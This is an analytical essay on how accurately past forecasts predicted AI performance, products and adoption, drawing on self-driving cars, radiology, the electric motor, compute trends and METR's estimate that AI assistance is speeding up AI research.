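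In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) call this pattern widespread but shallow. They showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation, according to a government database, and asked which ones they did and which of those AI helped with. More than 20 percent of workers use generative AI in four out of five occupations, but the share passes 70 percent in only one occupation in six and for no single task.

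When one accountant uses AI for a task and another doesn't, the limits of the technology can't be the whole reason, because both have access to much the same AI. Clerical workers use it much less than researchers' ratings of their tasks would predict, perhaps because of privacy rules or limited technical skills. People who use AI for one task also tend to take it up for others, which suggests that much of the effort of adopting it is in learning to use it at all. If so, workers within an occupation will keep using it for more tasks even after the number of users levels off.

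According to Stanford's summary, two regular surveys, including the one by Bick, Blandin and Deming, show the share of workers who use AI at work still rising towards half, while a third, by Jonathan Hartley and colleagues, shows it falling. All three miss people who use AI without knowing it, as Google's users did in 2019.

### Self-driving cars and a bet from 2010

Self-driving cars took much longer to go from demonstration to product. In March 2004 the American defence research agency DARPA offered a million dollars to the team whose vehicle could cross 142 miles of the Mojave Desert without a driver. The best vehicle covered a little over seven miles. In 2005 five vehicles finished a similar course. In November 2007 DARPA moved the contest to a mock town, where vehicles had to obey traffic laws among cars with human drivers, and six finished. Google hired several of the leading engineers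 and revealed its own self-driving cars in October 2010.

A month later the journalist Timothy Lee made a $500 bet with another journalist, Ryan Avent, who thought his infant daughter would never need to learn to drive. Lee bet that on her sixteenth birthday, in 2026, a person without a licence would not be able to get into a self-driving car in Washington, give an address in Philadelphia, fall asleep and wake up there. Under the terms in *A Bet* (Lee, 2010), the trip had to be legal, and the car had to be on general sale or available as a taxi, outside any limited trial. Nobody could help to guide it, either in the car or remotely. A third party agreed to judge any dispute.

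Lee gave four reasons for doubt:

- The cars of 2010 relied on a person to take over in difficult situations, and probably could not handle fog, rain or ice.
- Moving from a prototype to a product for the public almost always takes longer than people expect, especially when a fault can kill. A phone that drops a call is only annoying.
- Juries would punish a rich carmaker more harshly than an ordinary driver, so the cars would have to be much safer than people.
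- Regulators would fear the blame for a novel kind of death more than the blame for ordinary ones.

He added that the technical problems would have to be solved before the legal ones, because politicians would not start on the law until the cars had a safety record.

Lee won the bet when it came due in March 2026, because no company offered the trip (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had begun carrying ordinary passengers on motorways only in November 2025, and only in a few western cities. It had announced plans for Washington, but said the city would first have to write rules for driverless cars.

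Lee's reasoning was less accurate than the result suggests. He doubted that consumers would get self-driving cars before the 2030s, but Waymo began selling driverless rides to the public near Phoenix, Arizona, in October 2020. He expected an authoritarian Asian government to go first because he thought Western democracies were too timid. He was also wrong about the order of the two problems, at least in some states, since Nevada passed a law on self-driving cars in 2011, when the cars had almost no safety record. His point about the gap between a prototype and a product has held up best.

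Avent lost because of the bet's terms. If the bet had been about a ride within one American city, Avent would have won, provided the judge overlooked the help that Waymo's cars get from remote staff. The verdict on Brooks's taxi forecast also depends on whether that help is overlooked.

The commercialization lag was 13 years, from the mock town of 2007 to the first public service. In spring 2025 Waymo was giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week, or about 36,000 a day, which is less than 0.01% of the several hundred million trips US residents make daily. Other companies dropped out, including General Motors, which stopped funding its Cruise taxis in 2024, a year after California suspended their permits over an accident in which a car dragged a pedestrian.

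The contrast with chatbots fits Lee's remark about phone calls. A chatbot can go on sale while it is still wrong fairly often, because users can check its answers or ignore the mistakes. A robotaxi company has to be safe before it starts, and then has to buy cars, build depots and get permission in each new place.

### Radiologists after 2016

At a 2016 conference in Toronto, Geoffrey Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that deep learning would read medical images better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

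On a narrow reading, the forecast about performance came true quickly. In November 2017 researchers at Stanford reported that their network, CheXNet, detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than four radiologists did on average. By 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared several hundred AI tools for radiology, far more than for any other branch of medicine. In European surveys, the share of radiologists who said they used AI rose from about a fifth in 2018 to nearly half in 2024.

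Employment of radiologists rose instead. American training programmes offered a record number of radiology posts in 2025, hospitals struggled to fill vacancies, and radiologists' average pay had risen by almost half in a decade. The Mayo Clinic, which uses a great deal of AI, employed 55 percent more radiologists than in 2016. Training a radiologist takes about five years after medical school, so if hospitals had followed Hinton's advice to stop training them, the supply of new radiologists would have ended in about 2021, during a shortage.

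Part of the explanation is that each tool does so little. A typical one looks for a single problem, such as a bleed or a nodule, on one type of scan, while a radiologist has to notice anything that is wrong. Tools also tend to do worse on images from hospitals that did not supply their training data, as John Zech and colleagues found in 2018 for pneumonia detectors on X-rays. Radiologists also spend much of their day on other work, such as advising doctors and deciding which scans to order, and somebody has to be legally responsible for the report. When reading becomes quicker, doctors may order more scans.

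Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only the analysis of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. After ten years, his forecast about employment has proved wrong by every date he gave. He may still be right about reading images, where newer general models improve faster than the narrow tools of 2017. But even a correct forecast about images would have predicted hiring poorly, because the job involves more than reading them.

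### The argument that organisations set the pace

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, is the fullest statement of the view that AI will spread slowly. They argue that the invention of new methods, the development of products, and the adoption of those products each have their own timescale. They also count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades.

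They argue first that where errors can do serious harm, firms and regulators rightly adopt AI only as fast as they can establish that it is safe. One of their examples is a tool that hospitals bought to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It had looked accurate in the developer's tests, but an outside study found that it missed two-thirds of cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, and by then the prediction was of little use.

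The other part of the argument concerns reorganisation, and its classic source is *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) by the economic historian Paul David. David asked why computers had done so little for productivity and answered with the history of the electric motor. Edison opened a central power station in New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. It took roughly another twenty years for them to supply more than half. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with one big motor and kept the old system of shafts and belts, which saved some fuel. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, which let them put up lighter, single-storey buildings and arrange the machines in the order of the work. This required a new factory, and few owners would scrap one that still worked.

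If AI resembles the electric motor, giving office workers a chatbot is like using one big motor to turn the shafts a factory built for its steam engine. In that case, firms will gain much more once they redesign jobs around AI, and how soon that happens will depend on how quickly people work out a new arrangement and give up the old one.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, restate the position so that it no longer depends on slow technical progress. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think human and organisational change will be the main limit on how fast society changes. For instance, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years. They don't treat such limits as fixed, and want researchers to ask whether trials could be faster. They also think defending the status quo can hold back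 progress, as when people resist self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

One objection is that AI is spreading faster than the technologies on which the argument rests. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in their 2025 essay that counting users ignores how many hours people use AI and how little it costs to start. They said generative AI might turn out to have spread more slowly than the computer on a measure that included hours. Nobody can check this properly, because the government did not ask workers in 1984 how many hours they spent at a computer. But many early computer users were secretaries, who may well have used one for much of the day.

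Electric motors allow a rough comparison that does include intensity of use. Seventeen years after Edison's power station, motors supplied under 5 percent of factory power. Three and a half years after ChatGPT, generative AI was assisting with 6.3 percent of work hours. If that share kept growing at its recent rate of a little under 30 percent a year, it would pass half in about 2034, twelve years after ChatGPT. Motors took almost forty years to pass half of factory power. The comparison favors AI, because AI may do very little of the work in an hour it "assists", whereas the motor share counts only power that motors fully supplied.

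AI may spread faster than the electric motor did for other reasons. Workers can start using it without waiting for their employers, and many did. Economists at the Census Bureau found a jump in applications to start AI-related businesses in 2023, and new firms have no existing operations to reorganise. Unlike the motor, AI can write much of the software needed to connect it to a firm's systems, so better capabilities may shorten adoption. Reorganisation may still be slow, but these differences suggest that the motor's lag of several decades is closer to an upper bound than a best guess for AI.

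### Productivity so far

If the gains come from reorganisation, productivity should have changed little so far, and in most of the evidence it has changed little. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Sixty-nine percent of the firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. More than two-thirds of the executives used AI themselves, for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

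Workers report somewhat more. According to data on the FRED Blog, the time people say AI saved them rose from 1.6 to 2.2 percent of all work hours by the second quarter of 2026. In their working paper, Bick, Blandin and Deming estimated that savings of 1.4 percent could raise productivity by 1.1 percent. At the same ratio, savings of 2.2 percent would raise it by about 1.7 percent. That is about half a percentage point a year over the three and a half years since ChatGPT's release, which would be easy to miss among the normal fluctuations in national statistics.

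Even this depends on people accurately judging how long tasks take them, and they may not. In an early 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20 percent faster, but they had taken 19 percent longer. When METR repeated the trial with newer tools, the programmers were probably faster, but by then many refused to do tasks without AI, which made the comparison unreliable. Time saved may also never turn into output. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard matched surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found that chatbot users saved about 3 percent of their time, with no measurable effect on their earnings or hours.

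Studies of single tasks find much larger gains. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that customer-support staff at a software company resolved about 15 percent more problems an hour when given an AI assistant, and that the newest staff gained the most. These gains are consistent with small effects on the whole economy as long as AI assists only one work hour in sixteen.

Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues on average predict that AI will raise productivity at their firms by 1.4 percent and cut employment by 0.7 percent over the next three years. Their employees expect AI to raise employment by 0.5 percent.

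## Whether the errors were systematic, and why they happened

AI's performance has mostly improved faster than forecasters expected, while forecasts about products and adoption have erred in both directions. The table lists the main forecasts whose outcomes are already known. "Sooner" means that events moved faster than forecast, and "later" means that they moved slower.

| Question | Forecast | Method | Outcome |
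|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Hanson's language experts, 2013 and 2016: human level in 2093 or 2196 | Past progress extended at a steady pace | Sooner, if the chatbots of 2023 count |
| Performance | Hinton, 2016: networks read scans better than radiologists by 2021 | Judgment from early results | Later, by his own account |
| Performance | Thompson and colleagues, 2020: computing cost of fewer image errors | Fitted power law | Sooner, and far cheaper |
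| Performance | Hypermind forecasters, 2021: MATH and MMLU scores for 2022 | Prize contest | Sooner |
| Performance | Marcus, March 2022: deep learning is hitting a wall | Argument from limits | Sooner |
| Performance | Steinhardt, 2022: MATH and MMLU scores for 2023 | Trends plus listed improvements | About right |
| Performance | Tournament of 2022: three benchmarks and the Mathematical Olympiad | Forecasting teams | Sooner |
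| Performance | Marcus, December 2022: GPT-4 will still make up facts | Argument from known flaws | Right |
| Performance | AI researchers, 2023: theorems fit for a top journal by 2045 | Survey | Sooner |
| Performance | AI Digest readers, late 2024: five benchmarks for 2025 | Survey | About right |
| Performance | METR, March 2025: time horizon doubles every seven months | Exponential trend | Sooner |
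| Performance | Greenblatt's fastest scenario, 2025: eight-hour horizon by August | Expected gains from more training | Later |
| Performance | Cotra, January 2026: 24-hour horizon by December | Trend, set slightly higher | Sooner, by her own account |
| Performance | *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, February 2026: a plateau at a few hours | S-curves | Sooner |
| Performance | Expert panel, spring 2026: 3.4-hour horizon at 80 percent success by December | Survey | Sooner |
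| Product | Lee, 2010: no driverless trip from Washington to Philadelphia by 2026 | Usual gap between prototype and product | Right |
| Product | Car industry executives, around 2017: 18 promises now due | Company plans | Later |
| Product | Brooks, 2018: driverless taxis in a major city in 2032 or later | Usual gap between prototype and product | Sooner, if remote help is allowed |
| Product | Brooks, 2018: conversational agent with long-term context by 2025 | Judgment | Later, by his own strict scoring |
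| Product | Brooks, 2018: robots that deliver parcels or help the elderly, no earlier than 2025 and 2028 | Usual gap between prototype and product | Right so far |
| Product | Marcus, December 2022: GPT-4's output will not connect reliably to other software | Argument from known flaws | Sooner |
| Adoption | Gartner, 2015: self-driving cars reach the plateau by 2025 | Hype cycle | Later |
| Adoption | Hinton, 2016: no need to train more radiologists | Expected performance | Later |
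| Adoption | Hanson, 2016: the AI boom must soon bust | Earlier booms and high costs | Sooner (no bust) |
| Adoption | Hanson, 2016: AI will not remake the economy by 2036 | Argument from costs | Right so far |
| Adoption | Gartner, 2017: machine learning and deep learning reach the plateau by 2022 | Hype cycle | Sooner for consumers, later for firms building their own models |
| Adoption | AI Digest readers, late 2024: AI companies' revenue in 2025 | Survey | Sooner |
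| Adoption | US firms, 2025: share using AI six months later | Firms' own plans | Right |

### How much of the lean is real

Ten of the 15 performance forecasts were too slow and two were too fast. Of the 13 forecasts about products and adoption, four were too slow, four were too fast, four were about right, and one was wrong in both directions.

Ten of the 12 misses on performance were forecasts of slower progress than actually occurred. If the misses were independent and equally likely to be too slow or too fast, ten or more would be too slow about 2 percent of the time. But the ten slow misses come from only about five events: the arrival of capable chatbots, better methods for recognising images, the exam scores of 2022, the theorems of 2026, and the jump in time horizons since late 2025. The fast misses come from two events, and chance would produce a split at least as lopsided towards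 slow forecasts as five to two 23 percent of the time. The size of the misses is better evidence that the forecasts were systematically slow. The researchers' date for a publishable theorem was about 19 years too late, while Greenblatt's fastest scenario came true only half a year behind schedule.

Forecasts tended to underestimate AI progress even when they weren't selected for being famous failures. People remember Marcus's headline and Hinton's remark about radiologists because they turned out badly, so a collection of such remarks would exaggerate how often forecasters err. But organisers gathered five of the performance forecasts from whole groups before anyone knew the outcome, and four of those five underestimated progress. The fifth, which was about right, came from AI Digest's readers, half of whom already expected human-level AI by 2030.

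Until its deadline passes, a forecast can only be shown to be too slow. The researchers' forecast of 2045 for theorems has already proved too slow, but it's too early to tell whether they were too optimistic in expecting a robot to be able to wire a house by about 2040. The lean towards slow forecasts may therefore shrink somewhat as more deadlines pass. Organisers also mostly asked about tests that a computer can mark, and AI has improved fastest on those.

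AI forecasters have not always been too cautious. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. The tendency to forecast too slowly dates from the deep learning period, so a good explanation has to fit that period. It also has to explain why forecasts were too slow about performance more than about products and adoption.

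### Performance follows effort, and effort sped up

The consultant Richard Foster, whose 1986 book made the performance S-curve popular with managers, plotted performance against effort, not time. Asthana (1995) points out in *Jumping the technology s-curve* that time can stand in for effort only if spending on research and development is constant.

AI performance tends to respond to multiples of computing power, so a convenient version of Foster's curve is

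$$P = \frac{K}{1 + (E_0/E)^{a}}$$

where P is performance, K is the ceiling, E is effort, E₀ is the effort that brings performance to half the ceiling, and a sets the steepness. If effort doubles every d months, the time it takes to grow from E₁ to E₂ is

$$T = d \, \log_2\!\left(\frac{E_2}{E_1}\right)$$

Suppose a technology needs about a thousand times more effort, or ten doublings, to climb from 10 to 90 percent of its ceiling. The same technology, with the same ceiling, would take 20 years to make that climb if effort doubled every 24 months, but only five years if effort doubled every six months.

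A forecaster who plots performance against calendar time can easily miss this. While effort doubles at a steady rate, Foster's curve is also a logistic curve in time, with a growth rate of a ln 2 / d. A curve fitted to data from the slow period would therefore match that data well, but its growth rate would be a quarter of the later one, so it would overestimate the time to every remaining milestone by a factor of four.

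Something similar happened in AI. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) estimated the computation used to train 121 milestone systems from 1952 to 2022. Training computation doubled every 17 to 29 months before deep learning, roughly the pace of Moore's law, and every four to nine months from around 2010.

The fast pace has continued. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that training computation for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months and increasing about 10,000 times in total. Higher spending accounts for about three-quarters of this growth on a logarithmic scale. Training costs rose 3.5-fold a year, while each dollar spent on chips has bought about 1.5 times as much performance as the year before since 2023. Multiplying these rates gives 5.2, close to the measured fivefold growth. According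 to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

Rising effort explains why forecasts that extrapolated the old pace of progress, such as Hanson's formula, failed, but it explains later misses less well. Effort was already growing faster by around 2010, so Hypermind's forecasters could see a decade of fast growth in 2021, yet they still greatly underestimated the next year's MATH score. Thompson and colleagues plotted performance against computation, as Foster recommended, but were still far too pessimistic because better methods reduced the computation each gain required.

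Steady growth in effort also can't explain why progress sped up. Training computation has grown at about the same rate since 2020, but the doubling time of METR's time horizon has fallen from seven months to 3.6. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post written after METR's January 2026 update, suggests that effort still explains the change, because companies began putting large amounts of computation into reinforcement learning, which had previously received little. If reinforcement learning goes from 1 to 50 percent of a training budget that grows fivefold, its computation increases 250-fold. After that, it can grow only about as fast as the whole budget. The post therefore predicted that the pace would drop back in 2026 or 2027, but no drop had appeared by METR's November estimate.

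#### Effort as a decision

Foster's version only shifts the forecasting problem to predicting effort. Gans, Kearney and colleagues (2020), in *Choosing Technology*, argue that a technology has no single predetermined S-curve. The curve depends on how long firms explore before they exploit what they have. Their example is Better Place and Tesla, two electric car companies that bet on lithium-ion batteries in the late 2000s. Better Place used the batteries as they were and built stations to swap them. Tesla started with an expensive sports car and kept developing the battery. Better Place went into liquidation in 2013, while the cost of lithium-ion batteries fell 90 percent between 2010 and 2018.

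Two companies are too few to show how much of a curve comes from choice, and Gans and colleagues rely mainly on a stylised model of start-ups. But the idea that choices shape the curve fits AI. A forecaster in 2016 could not have inferred from facts about neural networks that companies would spend billions of dollars on a single model.

Growth in effort could also slow. Epoch AI finds that training runs have been lengthening 1.4-fold a year and argues that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. Leading models should reach that length around 2027. If nothing else changed, training computation would then grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, though developers could compensate by using more chips. Chip supply may be a tighter limit. Leading companies have increased their computing power partly by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips, and Epoch AI notes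 that once that share is large, their growth will depend on total production. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, compared with fivefold for training computation.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) turns this into a forecast by assuming that time horizons grow in proportion to computation:

$$\text{future horizon growth} = \frac{\text{past horizon growth}}{\text{past compute growth}} \times \text{future compute growth}$$

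If the horizon doubles every seven months and computation every 5.2 months, a slowdown to one doubling of computation a year would lengthen the horizon's doubling time to about 16 months. The paper uses OpenAI's own spending plans, which imply slower growth from about 2028. It assumes that the two growth rates stay proportional, which has already failed once, since horizons sped up in 2026 without faster growth in computation. Still, if growth in effort slows, forecasters who extend today's pace will predict progress that is too fast, the opposite of the mistake forecasters made in the 2010s.

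### Which past cases to compare AI with

In 2016, forecasters who compared deep learning with earlier AI booms expected a collapse, while those who compared it with computing hardware expected performance to keep growing exponentially. So far, the hardware comparison has been more accurate.

Two earlier AI booms had ended in funding collapses, in the 1970s and the late 1980s, but two cases are a thin basis for a forecast. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a probability from few cases, gives the chance of another collapse after s collapses in n booms as (s + 1)/(n + 2), or 3/4 here. That leaves a one in four chance that the boom would last, which is far from Hanson's claim that it "must soon bust". The booms also tracked money and enthusiasm, so they were evidence about how long investors would keep paying and only indirectly about what the systems could do.

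Computing hardware was the better comparison for performance, and a forecaster had reason to choose it in advance because Nagy and colleagues had published favorable results for simple trend rules in 2013. But the hardware comparison underestimated the speed of progress, even though it got the direction right. At the recent rate of improvement in chips per dollar, 49 percent a year, training computation would have grown about tenfold since 2020, but it grew 10,000-fold.

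A poor choice of reference class also can't explain why the trend forecasts were too slow. METR extrapolated from AI's own record, the closest comparison available, and within a year its forecast was far short of actual progress.

#### What the historical lags got right

The case for using reference classes is strongest where people had to build, install or trust something. A forecaster who started from the usual gap between a demonstration and a product would have doubted the car executives and been right about all 18 promises. The same starting point would also have worked for home robots and cast doubt on Hinton's advice about radiologists.

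Heavy spending did not remove those lags. Companies invested heavily in self-driving cars, but the cars were still slow to reach paying passengers. Foster's argument therefore works much better for performance than for products that must be safe before anyone can sell them.

Kahneman and Tversky's warning about exceptions also holds up. In the 2022 tournament, climate specialists and AI specialists both expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, but only the AI specialists were more accurate than the superforecasters. The two groups' confidence did not indicate which would be right.

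Forecasters can also use a reference class without assuming that technologies pass through phases of fixed length. *Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025) brings together a decade of work on models built from technologies' performance curves. A forecaster who applied Farmer and Lafond's version to AI would still have started from too slow a trend, but would at least have had a range around it.

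### One label for several technologies

"Deep learning" covers chess programs, image classifiers, chatbots and the software in driverless cars. A curve fitted to all of them will fail if they improve at different rates, or if a new method restarts growth as an old one levels off, as in stacked S-curves.

Reasoning models are the clearest case. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since those models appeared in September 2024, while non-reasoning models have gained 6 points a year. Epoch AI also fitted several curves to four measures of ability and compared how well each predicted held-out data. For three of the measures, it found strong evidence of a speed-up, and two separate straight lines gave the best predictions. Epoch AI tentatively attributes the speed-up to reasoning models.

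This helps explain the misses in forecasts that ran from 2024 into 2026, but not the earlier misses, because Minerva made its jump on MATH two years before the first reasoning model. Minerva was a language model with extra training on mathematical text, so Hypermind's forecasters would have needed to foresee a different change.

Treating deep learning as one technology also produces errors in the other direction. Hinton extrapolated from success at classifying images to all of a radiologist's work, and many people treated progress in recognising objects on the road as progress in driving. Those forecasts predicted progress that was too fast. Marcus's claim that deep learning was hitting a wall also covered the whole field, but it predicted progress that was too slow. So the explanation fits the mixed record on products and adoption better than it fits the one-sided record on performance.

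Splitting a technology into parts is also easy to misuse, because after the fact a forecaster can always keep splitting until each part fits its own curve. The split helps with forecasting only if someone can say in advance which new method is coming and how much it will add. Steinhardt tried to list the likely improvements one by one and still missed one.

### Software that travels over existing networks

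ChatGPT spread faster than Edison's electricity or Waymo's taxis largely because a chatbot needs no new wires, roads or factories. This fits Bento and Wilson's finding that technologies able to use existing infrastructure had shorter formative phases.

Forecasters underestimated revenue growth more clearly than any other measure of adoption. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold in 2026 up to the time of writing. Part of this acceleration came from Anthropic's rising share of the total, since Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold.

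Total revenue can grow faster each year even when each company's growth rate stays the same. Suppose one company has revenue of 9 and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another has revenue of 1 and grows tenfold. Their total grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third. Forecasters who assumed that total revenue would double or triple in 2025 were extrapolating an average growth rate that was bound to rise if each company kept growing at its previous rate.

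Existing networks explain how quickly people got access to AI much better than they explain how quickly people changed their work. They reach every office, yet generative AI assists with only 6.3 percent of American work hours. Easy access also doesn't directly improve performance, where the errors were most one-sided. It may do so indirectly because, as Todd notes, revenue pays for more computation. The stage models that treat performance and adoption as separate curves leave out this link.

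Few people published dated forecasts of how many people would use chatbots, so there is little error to explain. The closest to such a forecast is Brooks's estimate that software takes twenty years or more to reach mass adoption, which he published after ChatGPT had already spread.

### AI that speeds up AI research

If AI systems help to build their successors, better performance increases the effort that goes into improving them, and a curve that depends only on the date will underestimate progress. The most detailed evidence comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026.

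A small METR team worked on the review for 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team examined performance data for released and unreleased models, training computation, staffing figures and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR found a twofold speed-up, which it illustrated by noting that Anthropic's models gained about as much on benchmarks in the year to October 2026 as in the previous two years (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

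METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the speed-up. It tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration and that other factors mattered more in late 2025.

The finding surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz also puts the measured pace several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario many readers considered extreme when it came out in 2025.

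#### How firm the finding is

Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and is only 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. The benchmarks consist of tasks that a computer or a language model can grade, so the pace on messier work may have changed less. Anthropic's redactions include METR's analysis of several possible bottlenecks. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models.

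The blogger nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong. On Epoch AI's index, the rate of improvement in OpenAI's models roughly doubled in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's rate rose by a similar factor, but not until late 2025. Each company sped up once, at different times, so the industry's frontier did not reach four times its old rate. On this reading, Anthropic's acceleration is the gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, which arrived there a year later than at OpenAI.

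This objection is serious because it relies only on public data and a cause that everyone accepts. METR's judgment that AI assistance explains most of the current pace counts against it, but the reasons for that judgment are redacted. More data may not settle the matter quickly. A single late gain from reinforcement learning would raise the pace once, to a new steady level. AI assistance could produce the same pattern for a while, because each improvement is harder to find than the last, so AI would have to help more and more just to keep the pace constant.

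Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what METR's estimate would imply. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The argument has three steps:

1. Progress comes from training computation and from better algorithms. If the two contribute equally and only the algorithms speed up, they must improve three times as fast for total progress to double. If algorithms contribute two-thirds, the figure is 2.5. Cotra allows for 2 to 3.
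2. Better algorithms need both researchers' work and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computation is fixed, output rises with the square root of labor, so the labor must rise by the square of 2 to 3, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Improvements get harder to find as the easy ones run out, so the necessary factor is now higher still, perhaps about 10.

Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times, which Cotra finds surprisingly close. But such reports are weak support. In a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) wrote that a staff survey on AI use provided little evidence because of its small sample, its coarse questions, its framing, and people's poor judgment of such gains. A tenfold gain would also be hard to reconcile with the assessment's statement that AI can't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the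 most important parts of training a model, unless AI is much better at assisting researchers than at replacing them.

Even if METR is right, AI assistance could explain only about the last year of errors, because experienced programmers in METR's trial were still slower with AI than without it in early 2025. It could help to explain why METR's trend, the February 2026 S-curves and Cotra's January forecast were too slow, but not the errors of 2021 to 2024.

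How far the feedback can go depends partly on computation. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training computation, which is evidence against the view that extra research labor barely helps unless computation also grows faster. The speed-up doesn't test a more moderate view, which Davidson finds more plausible, that limited computation would cap progress at several times today's pace. Some algorithms may also work only at larger scales, and researchers could not discover those before companies built large enough data centers.
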